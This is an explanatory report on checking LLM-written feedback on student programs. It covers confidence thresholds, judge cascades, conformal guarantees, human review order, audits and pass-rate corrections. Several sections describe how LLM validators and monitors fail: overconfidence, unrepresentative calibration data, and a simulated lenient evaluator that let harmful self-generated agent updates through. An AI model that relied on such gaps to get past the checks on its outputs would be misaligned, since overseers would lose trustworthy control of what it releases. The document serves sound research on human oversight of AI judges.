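It's better to apply the rule in code than to ask the model whether to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating it. The prompt stated how accurate such predictions usually were. GPT-5-nano usually escalated when the stated accuracy was below about 91%, while the larger GPT-5-mini usually did so only when it was below about 53%.

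Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as a review should have made both send a sample to a person when its chance of being correct was below 75%. With this instruction and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Code that compared the estimated chance with the 75% threshold would have made the right choice every time.

Getting accurate probabilities is the harder part. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the models' choices implied overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. If a validator is set to release only comments with at most a 7.5% chance of being wrong, but overestimates its accuracy by 5 percentage points, it will release comments with up to a 12.5% chance of being wrong.

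### Selective evaluation, step by step

Selective evaluation replaces the validator's stated confidence with an error rate measured on human labels. The validator's verdict stands only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the rest go elsewhere. For passed feedback, it works like this:

1. People label a random sample of feedback that the validator passed, without seeing its confidence.
2. The developer records the validator's confidence in each pass.
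3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer counts how many comments it would accept and how many of those are wrong.
4. A standard formula (the Clopper–Pearson bound) gives the highest true error rate that is reasonably consistent with those counts.
5. The developer lowers the threshold until just before this bound exceeds the chosen limit, then reports the share of comments left to people.

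Here is an invented sample of 200 passed comments, with a limit of 7.5%:

| Lowest confidence accepted | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound (95% confidence) | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 70% |
| 0.90 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% | 6.3% | 40% |
| 0.80 | 160 | 7 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 20% |
| Any | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 10.7% | 0% |

The right choice is 0.90, which leaves 40% of the comments for people to review. The observed error rate is below 7.5% in every row, so a developer who ignored the bound would release every comment.

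Stricter limits on the error rate require more labelled comments. Even if none of the accepted comments is wrong, it takes 39 of them to establish an error rate below 7.5%, 59 for 5% and about 300 for 1%. If wrongly suggesting that a student copied code costs $1,000, the cost rule gives a limit of 0.3%, which would take about 1,000 labelled comments with no errors, more than most courses could collect.

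The bound applies to the average error rate of accepted comments, while the cost rule applies to each comment. In the table, the 40 comments with confidence between 0.80 and 0.90 include 4 errors, or 10%. A person should review these comments even if the average error rate above 0.80 were acceptable.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) recounts that researchers had also used it to pass uncertain grades to human markers before today's large models.

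### "Trust or Escalate"

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies the method to language-model judges that choose the better of two texts. The user sets a minimum rate of agreement with people, and the procedure finds thresholds that meet it with at least 90% probability.

The judges were overconfident when asked how sure they were, so the team measured confidence with "simulated annotators". The prompt shows the judge five examples of one person's preferences and asks for a verdict. The system repeats this with examples from four other people, and confidence is the average probability across the five runs. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low.

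With GPT-4 as the judge, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095 on chatbot answers and from 0.196 to 0.039 on summaries. Most of the improvement didn't depend on imitating anyone, because giving the examples random labels still reduced the gaps to 0.113 and 0.079. Much of it seems to come from varying the examples in the prompt, which is convenient for developers who don't have labels from several people.

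The system also uses a cascade to save money. Mistral 7B, a small model, judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, GPT-3.5 judges next. GPT-4 judges only if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough either. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the cascade decided 55.7% of cases. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, close to the guaranteed rate. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen from observed agreement without the bound, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85%, the cascade decided 63.2% of cases.

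### Stronger judges and more evidence

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade with current models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV is a cheap service that returns a probability for each possible verdict but no text. The cascade accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 pairs of answers, it sent 31% of cases to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 for everything, and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate. On two new sets of harder questions, it sent 74% of cases to GPT-6 and matched GPT-6's accuracy.

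About 100 labels per task were enough to set the threshold. Using a confidence bound to choose it reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%. But JEV's confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, and other judges tend to repeat its most confident errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. A second model therefore saves money but can't replace the final human review.

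A validator's verdict is sometimes uncertain because the model lacks information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let a judge model search the web and try again when its first verdict was uncertain, before abstaining. The second verdict had a separate threshold. They used 2,000 questions from each of four factual datasets and allowed up to 20% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, searching raised the share of cases that one judge could decide from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, and raised another judge's share from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA.

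For feedback on code, the equivalent would be to run the student's program on an extra test and show the validator the result. This is cheaper than a review and worth trying first. But with a 5% limit on errors, the judges in the study could decide almost nothing on most of the datasets, even after searching. They also decided fewer cases when a larger model had written the answers. (Another model supplied the "correct" labels by comparing answers with references, so these figures depend partly on that model's accuracy.)

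### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a related method that limits the average loss on new cases. With *n* labelled cases, of which *w* would be both accepted and wrong, it chooses the lowest threshold at which

(*w* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the limit.

Adding 1 counts the next case as an error. In the table of 200 comments above, accepting every comment gives 15 / 201, or just under 7.5%, so this method would release all 200. The earlier method released only 120 because its bound had to hold with 95% confidence, while this method's bound holds only on average.

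The two methods also count errors differently. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal risk control with panels of judges on 1,800 human-labelled pairs of chatbot replies. Its 10% limit applies to wrong verdicts that are accepted, as a share of all pairs. On one dataset of social chat, a panel's verdicts were accepted for 49.5% of pairs, and 9.7% of all pairs had an accepted verdict that was wrong. This was within the limit, but it meant that about one in five accepted verdicts was wrong. A teacher who read "10% risk" would probably expect one in ten.

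These results aren't a ranking, because the tasks and limits differ, but they show how much work can remain for people:

| Study | Task | Error limit | Decided automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Choosing the better summary | 10% of accepted verdicts | 56% |
| Jung and colleagues | Choosing the better chatbot answer | 15% of accepted verdicts | 63% |
| Badshah and colleagues | Checking answers, Natural Questions (Qwen3-8B as judge) | 20% of accepted verdicts | 82% |
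| Badshah and colleagues | The same | 5% of accepted verdicts | 0% |
| Cheng, Dai and colleagues | Choosing the better reply in social chat | 10% of all pairs | 50% |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Yes-or-no rubric items on science answers | 5% of accepted verdicts (measured, with no guarantee) | 11–20% in the best runs |

The last row is the closest to a feedback checklist, and its results are discouraging. The models tested are weaker than the best current ones, so a new validator might do considerably better. None of the methods with guarantees was tested on checklists for feedback. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier paper from Badshah's team on a method for comparing pairs, lists rubric-based scoring as future work.

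### When the guarantees fail

All of these guarantees require labelled cases that resemble the ones the system will handle. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that a guarantee for catching bad citations depended on how hard it was to spot the bad examples used for calibration. Recalibrating on examples from actual use restored the guarantee but required more reviews. Developers of feedback systems should therefore calibrate on the generator's real mistakes, because invented errors are likely to be easier to catch.

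Labeling more cases doesn't fix an unrepresentative sample. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated an evaluator that was far more lenient in use than on the calibration cases. Even with samples of 100,000, the procedure accepted at least one harmful update in every one of the 3,000 runs.

Milder changes had less effect. Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' output and tested on others', and the guarantee still held. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, when many of the results had changed, and error rates stayed within the limits, but they still advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the generator or the judge.

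A second weakness is that the guarantees are averages, which can hide a group with many more errors. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, built a system to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights and send uncertain cases to a lawyer. With a 95% accuracy target, it decided only 14% of cases, at 96.8% accuracy. It missed the target in 1.5% of random splits for the common outcome, where the court finds a violation, but in 46% for the rare outcome, which makes up about 10% of cases, because the calibration samples contained too few of these cases. A feedback system could meet its error limit overall while often being wrong about unusual but correct programs.

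Retries cause a third problem because they change the mix of cases. If a developer calibrates on first drafts, the threshold won't suit comments that pass on a retry, which are wrong more often. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured a similar effect in a robot controller that replans when its uncertainty is high. The threshold was set so that 10% of uncertainty readings would exceed it, but 15.6% did on ordinary runs and 33.3% on the controller's own replans.

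Calibration should cover the whole loop, with the same retry limit and stopping rules as the live system, and the error rate on retried comments should be checked separately. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly runs its loop on calibration cases with several maximum numbers of rounds and keeps only the limits that pass a statistical test. Panels of judges should also be calibrated as a whole. When Cheng, Dai and colleagues calibrated each judge separately and then took a majority vote, the error rate rose to between 11.8% and 15.4%, above the 10% limit.

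The threshold search also relies on errors becoming rarer as confidence rises. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this does not hold reliably when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. When one large model judged summaries, the higher of two confidence thresholds had the higher error rate in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. Random order would give about 50%. A yes-or-no check should be less affected, but a validator that picks the best of several drafts might have the same problem.

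Most of this research counts the cases left to people but doesn't have anyone review them. This is true of the studies by Jung and colleagues, Badshah and colleagues, Cheng, Dai and colleagues, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, and Saka. Cheng, Dai and colleagues assign no penalty to abstention, and Saka counts an error as "caught" once the system escalates it. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that an abstention rate alone can't show whether a system is fit for use, and includes the outcome of human review in its assessment.

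### Withholding, discarding or adding a warning

Withholding a comment is sometimes better than sending it to a person. Suppose a review costs $3 and would give the student a valid comment. If having no comment costs the student the equivalent of $2, withholding is cheaper than reviewing. It is also cheaper than releasing the comment unreviewed when the chance of error exceeds 2 / 40, or 5%, where $40 is the cost of a wrong comment. If having no comment costs the student $10, reviewing is cheaper than withholding.

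Withholding feedback that fails validation suits optional advice, such as the notes to reviewers at ICLR 2025. It works poorly when the comment is the only feedback a student will get, although the system can show unit test results instead. It also affects students unevenly, because those with the hardest problems or the most unusual solutions are the most likely to get no comment.

Discarding failed samples suits training data, but it can tilt a dataset towards easy cases. *ToolLoop* reduces this risk by repairing failures first. In the 1,000-comment example with the stricter validator, discarding comments that failed three times would reduce the share of hard tasks from 20% to about 13%. Discarding can also remove legitimate disagreement. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 82% of people agreed with the majority on pairs the system left undecided, compared with 90% on pairs it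 decided. A dataset built only from the decided pairs would make people appear to agree more than they do.

Developers can limit how much discarding samples skews the data toward easy tasks by recording what they discard, generating more hard tasks as replacements, and paying people to label a random portion of the discarded samples.

Releasing feedback with a warning takes almost no extra work, but it leaves the checking to the reader. That may be reasonable for peer reviewers, who know the paper and can ignore a bad suggestion. Students often can't spot a bad suggestion, so a general notice that "AI can make mistakes" probably won't protect them. A specific warning is more useful because the student can act on it. For example, if the validator couldn't confirm a claim about line 4 of `count_passes`, the system could tell the student so and suggest running the function on a list that contains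 a score of exactly 50.

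## How should people review escalated cases and audit the rest?

A person reviewing an escalated comment should judge it before seeing the validator's results. The reviewer starts with the material the validator was given: the exercise, the student's work, any test results, the checklist and the latest draft. After recording a verdict on each criterion, the reviewer opens the rest of the file, which contains the criteria the validator marked as failed, its reasons and the earlier drafts. The reviewer can then change the verdict, and the system keeps both the original and the revised one.

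The order matters because people drift towards a model's answer when they see it first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, the majority view matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without its suggestions and 81% to 87% when they saw them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, so hiding a validator's verdict probably wouldn't slow reviewers down much.

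Labels that people make after seeing a model's suggestions also make the model look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed labels and wrongly added ones, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when they measured it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. This is a further reason to doubt the final scores in the course-feedback study by Cao and colleagues, where assistants checked GPT-4o's verdicts instead of reaching their own.

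The crowdworkers had a subjective task and no special training, but AI can mislead experts too. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led the expert to change a correct judgement. The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, though the more experienced ones relied on it less.

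Neither experiment involved feedback on student work, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The validator's reasons are still worth showing afterwards, because reviewers miss things too. *Artificial Authority*, a medical review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a GPT-4o judge that caught clinical errors the human reviewers had overlooked, such as the inclusion of medicines that weren't for asthma.

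If the queue contains only rejected comments, the reviewer knows that every one failed, even when the verdict is hidden. Mixing in some passed comments solves this, and if the developer picks them at random, they can also serve as the audit described below.

### When reviewers disagree

Experts agree on most feedback, but not closely enough to rely on one reviewer for every case. The *DeanLLM* coders reached a kappa of only 0.637 on their shared sample. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three clinicians rated answers to patients' questions. All three agreed on 66% of the labels, and at least two agreed on 96%.

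Reviewers may agree more often when they judge single claims rather than whole sentences. In another study in the same review, clinicians checking statements against patient records agreed on 89% of single claims extracted from model-written text, but on only 67% of whole sentences written by people. Some of that gap may come from who wrote the text, but asking reviewers to judge each claim in a comment separately is easy to try.

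A third reviewer can settle a case by majority, but the developer should also find out why the first two disagreed. If one of them overlooked a line of code, pointing it out is enough. If both saw the same evidence and still disagree about whether a hint gives too much away, the criterion needs an example of an acceptable hint and one of a hint that reveals too much. If trained reviewers still keep disagreeing after that, the criterion is a poor reason to withhold feedback, and the developer could keep it as advice to the generator instead.

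In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) resolved such problems before the main review began. Three reviewers separately labelled 20 practice items, discussed their disagreements with a fourth researcher, and wrote down the rules they agreed on. They then labelled 100 new items independently. Going by the paper's agreement figures, all three gave the same overall verdict on about 88 of them. Having several people review everything is expensive, but a second review of perhaps one case in ten should be enough to reveal unclear criteria.

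### How much reviewing can people do?

At five minutes each, reviewing 120 escalations per 1,000 comments takes ten hours. If all 120 arrive on the evening of a deadline and one instructor can spare two hours a day, the last student waits five days.

Five minutes is an assumption, and actual review times vary a lot. In *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), ten people with teaching experience reviewed generated comments on introductory Python programs. Each got through about 18 comments in 12 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. In one study that Genovese and colleagues describe, physicians took about ten minutes to assess a clinical summary. Escalated comments should take longer than ordinary ones because the tasks are harder and there are several drafts to read.

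Quick reviews can also be shallow. In 30% of the 178 reviews that Tang and colleagues observed, the reviewer settled the comment without touching the student's code. These reviewers may have read the code, since it was on the same screen, but a reviewer who reads only the comment can't catch a false claim about line 4 of `count_passes`.

The closest evidence on how a growing queue affects review quality comes from the pathology experiment, where half of the estimates had a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI. They didn't abandon correct judgements because of the AI any more often, but when they did, their errors were larger. A rushed reviewer who can see the validator's verdict will probably tend to confirm it, in which case the review takes time but adds little.

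False alarms alone can fill a review queue. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for fabricated references in papers, where a person has to check every flag. The tools wrongly flagged 4% to 70% of genuine references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the fakes and flagged 15% of the genuine references. If 20 of 1,000 references were fake, it would flag about 18 fakes and 151 genuine references. At five minutes per flag, people would spend 14 hours finding those 18 fakes.

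When the queue holds more comments than reviewers can handle, it's better to withhold some comments, or show students their test results instead, than to ask reviewers to speed up. The developer can also start by fixing the criterion that causes the most false rejections. Planting a few comments with known errors in the queue shows whether reviewers are still catching the errors.

### Auditing what the validator passed

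In an audit, people check a random sample of the feedback that passed. They can find errors that every escalation trigger missed.

Suppose reviewers check 200 passed comments and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 1.5%. The audit therefore rules out higher error rates at 95% confidence, but about 15 in every 1,000 passed comments could still be wrong. If reviewers miss one wrong comment in five, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.9%.

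Published audits have usually found something. Those below concern test questions, not comments on student work, but in each case models had checked every item before people did:

| Pipeline | Passed items that people checked | Share with faults | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, questions for search agents | 100 | 6% | 2–13% |
| *RefusalBench*, single-document questions | 180 | 7% | 4–12% |
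| *RefusalBench*, multi-document questions | 180 | 12% | 7–17% |
| Cheng and colleagues, harder maths problems | 2,299 (all that passed) | 25% | |

The two middle rows come from *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive are flawed. To be included, an item needed approval from every model on a panel. This was a demanding rule because the models often disagreed, with kappas as low as 0.06. A single expert still rejected 7% and 12% of the items that passed.

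Yao and colleagues took several precautions that would suit a feedback audit. They sampled at least five questions of every type, so that rare types were checked too. They hid the pipeline's explanations from the reviewers, and they calculated the fault rate before removing the faulty items.

The error rate that remains after an audit is easy to misstate. Suppose 1,000 comments pass, and reviewers audit 100 of them and remove 6 bad ones. The other 900 probably contain about 54 more, so the best estimate of the remaining error rate is 54 out of 994, or 5.4%. A rate of zero would describe only the audited comments after the bad ones were removed. To measure the remaining comments directly, the developer would have to draw a new sample.

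Auditing 200 comments at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, more than reviewing the escalations does. Reviewers can spread this work over a ten-week course by checking 20 comments a week, provided the generator, validator and checklist stay the same throughout.

### Can the validator's own pass rate measure quality?

The share of drafts that a validator passes costs nothing extra to collect, so it is tempting to treat it as a measure of the generator. If *g* is again the share of valid drafts, and *t* and *f* are the validator's true and false acceptance rates, the pass rate is

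*P* = *g* × *t* + (1 − *g*) × *f*.

Solving for *g* gives

*g* = (*P* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges. The regression that Jain and colleagues fitted to 14 validators serves a similar purpose.

The trouble lies in the denominator. With the typical validator from the programming study (*t* = 0.96 and *f* = 0.75), *t* − *f* is only 0.21, so a change of one percentage point in *P* moves the estimate by 1 / 0.21, or almost five points:

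| Pass rate *P* | Estimated share of valid drafts |
|---|---|
| 93.4% | 87.6% |
| 94.4% | 92.4% |
| 95.4% | 97.1% |
| 96.4% | 101.9% |

The last row contains an impossible value, but ordinary chance could produce it. A validator this weak can't distinguish a good generator from a mediocre one.

The values of *t* and *f* are themselves estimates from labelled examples, and a confidence interval has to reflect that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

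1.96 / (*t* − *f*) × √( *P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *g*² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁ ).

*n* is the number of drafts that only the validator checks, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of valid and invalid drafts that people have labelled. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty in *P*, *f* and *t*, respectively.

Suppose the validator checks 1,000 drafts, and people label a separate random sample of 200 and find 185 valid. With the weak validator, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Ignoring the validator and reporting that 185 of 200 were valid gives a margin of under 4 points.

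Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate beats human labels alone. Its advantage is greatest when about half of the outputs are valid, but usually far more than half of feedback is valid. By their formula, if 92.5% of drafts are valid and the validator is equally accurate on valid and invalid drafts, it would have to be right about 94% of the time for the corrected estimate to be better, even with unlimited drafts to check. None of the seven judges they considered was accurate enough on a benchmark of human preferences, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

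A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the share of valid drafts in the human sample and adjusts it:

estimate = share valid in the sample + *λ* × (pass rate on the new drafts − pass rate on the sample).

The weight *λ* depends on how informative the validator is. With a useless validator it goes to zero, leaving the human result untouched. The table compares the approximate margins in the example above, with a much stronger validator for contrast:

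| Method | Weak validator (*t* = 0.96, *f* = 0.75) | Strong validator (*t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±3.7 points | ±3.7 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±16 points | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points | ±2.8 points |

The weak validator adds almost nothing under any method. The strong one makes the 200 labels worth roughly 340.

Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ and related estimators become biased if the share of valid drafts differs between the labelled sample and the new batch, as it might if the labels came from last year's course. The corrected pass rate avoids this bias, but only if *t* and *f* are the same in both.

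A judge's error rates often differ between the models it assesses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But when Mistral Large was the judge and the correction used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers (*t* − *f* was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen). PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

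A developer who upgrades the generator but reuses the old *t* and *f* could make the same mistake and conclude that the better generator is worse. Fiedler recommends reporting *t*, *f* and their difference, each with a confidence interval, and stating whether the compared models shared one set of labels. When *t* − *f* is small, the right response is to make a weaker claim rather than try several methods and pick the most favorable result.

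For most feedback systems, the practical choice is to label a fresh random sample of drafts, both passed and rejected, and report the result with its confidence interval. PPI++ is worth adding if the validator turns out to be strong.

### ValiAssist: turning one edit into a rule

Reviewers often correct the same fault repeatedly. The instructors Tang and colleagues observed had no way to record a decision and apply it elsewhere, so they had to make it again each time. *ValiAssist* infers a rule from a single edit and applies it to the other comments.

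For instance, an instructor might remove `s >= 50` from the comment on `count_passes` and suggest a test case instead. The resulting rule could look like this:

```
when:  has(feedback, "corrected code")
then:  replace("corrected code", "a test case that exposes the error")
```

The condition can refer to the student's code as well as the feedback. GPT-4o proposes several candidate rules, and the system tries them on the original comment and keeps the one whose result most resembles the instructor's edit. The instructor can correct the rule, add examples, and see which words triggered it. The system also warns if a new rule conflicts with an old one.

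When the rule runs on other comments, ordinary code checks exact wording and length, and GPT-4o judges everything else. After revising a comment, the system checks the conditions again and revises it again if any still apply, up to a fixed limit. This repair loop is like those described earlier, except that its criteria come from the instructor's edits.

Sixteen people with programming and teaching experience tried *ValiAssist* and a version with criteria in plain language. The comments they approved met 91% of their own criteria with *ValiAssist*, compared with 57% with the other version. In another task, they repaired faulty criteria, which gave the right verdict on 77% of test cases after repair with *ValiAssist*, compared with 32% with the other version. They didn't review significantly more comments with *ValiAssist*.

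How people worked probably explains much of this. With *ValiAssist* they ran their criteria nearly twice as often, looked at about six proposed revisions per run instead of ten, and edited the criteria between runs. One participant using plain language wrote five criteria, never returned to them, and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them.

The matching is much less reliable without a person checking it. On 240 test cases, the inferred rules were right about whether a comment needed changing only 68% of the time. They missed 31% of the comments that needed the change, and 28% of those they selected didn't need it. Plain-language criteria, written by the people who had made the edits, missed only 1%, but 39% of the comments they selected didn't need the change. An instructor who applied an inferred rule to a whole class without checking the results would therefore leave many faults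 in place.

The 91% also measures agreement with each person's own criteria, which might be few or unwise. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 instructors wrote 83 criteria, which the team sorted into ten kinds. A third were about cutting unnecessary text and a quarter were about not giving away the solution. None of the ten kinds was about whether the comment's claims were true. Learning from edits seems a good way to capture teaching style, but accuracy criteria will have to come from elsewhere. Each participant used each version for only about half an hour, and no students received the feedback.

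### Using the results to improve the loop

Reviewers should record the cause of each fault as well as the verdict, because different causes need different fixes:

| What the reviewer finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| The validator rejected valid feedback | Reword the criterion, or add the case as an example |
| The validator missed a fault that is on the checklist | Check that it had the right source; try a separate call or a different model |
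| The fault isn't on the checklist | Add a criterion, then run it on feedback that people have already accepted |
| The generator keeps making the same mistake | Change the generator's prompt |
| Reviewers disagree about the criterion | Clarify it with examples, or stop using it to withhold feedback |

Yao and colleagues used their audit to trace each recurring fault to the stage that caused it, then changed that stage for future runs instead of fixing individual items.

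The developer should keep some labelled comments out of this process. Otherwise, they will test the validator only on the cases used to tune it, as happened with the ICLR 2025 feedback agent.

Escalated cases can supply some of the labels for estimating *t* and *f* again after a change, but only if the developer weights them properly. Take the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, where the lenient validator passes 880 and rejects 120. Suppose people review all 120 rejected drafts and find 40 valid, then audit 200 of the passed ones and find 27 invalid. Scaled up to all 880, that is about 119 invalid and 761 valid drafts:

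*t* = 761 / (761 + 40) ≈ 95%

*f* = 119 / (119 + 80) ≈ 60%.

Pooling the 320 labels would give 81% and 25%, because reviewers saw every rejected draft but fewer than a quarter of the passed ones. The validator would seem to let through only a quarter of the bad feedback, when it actually lets through more than half.
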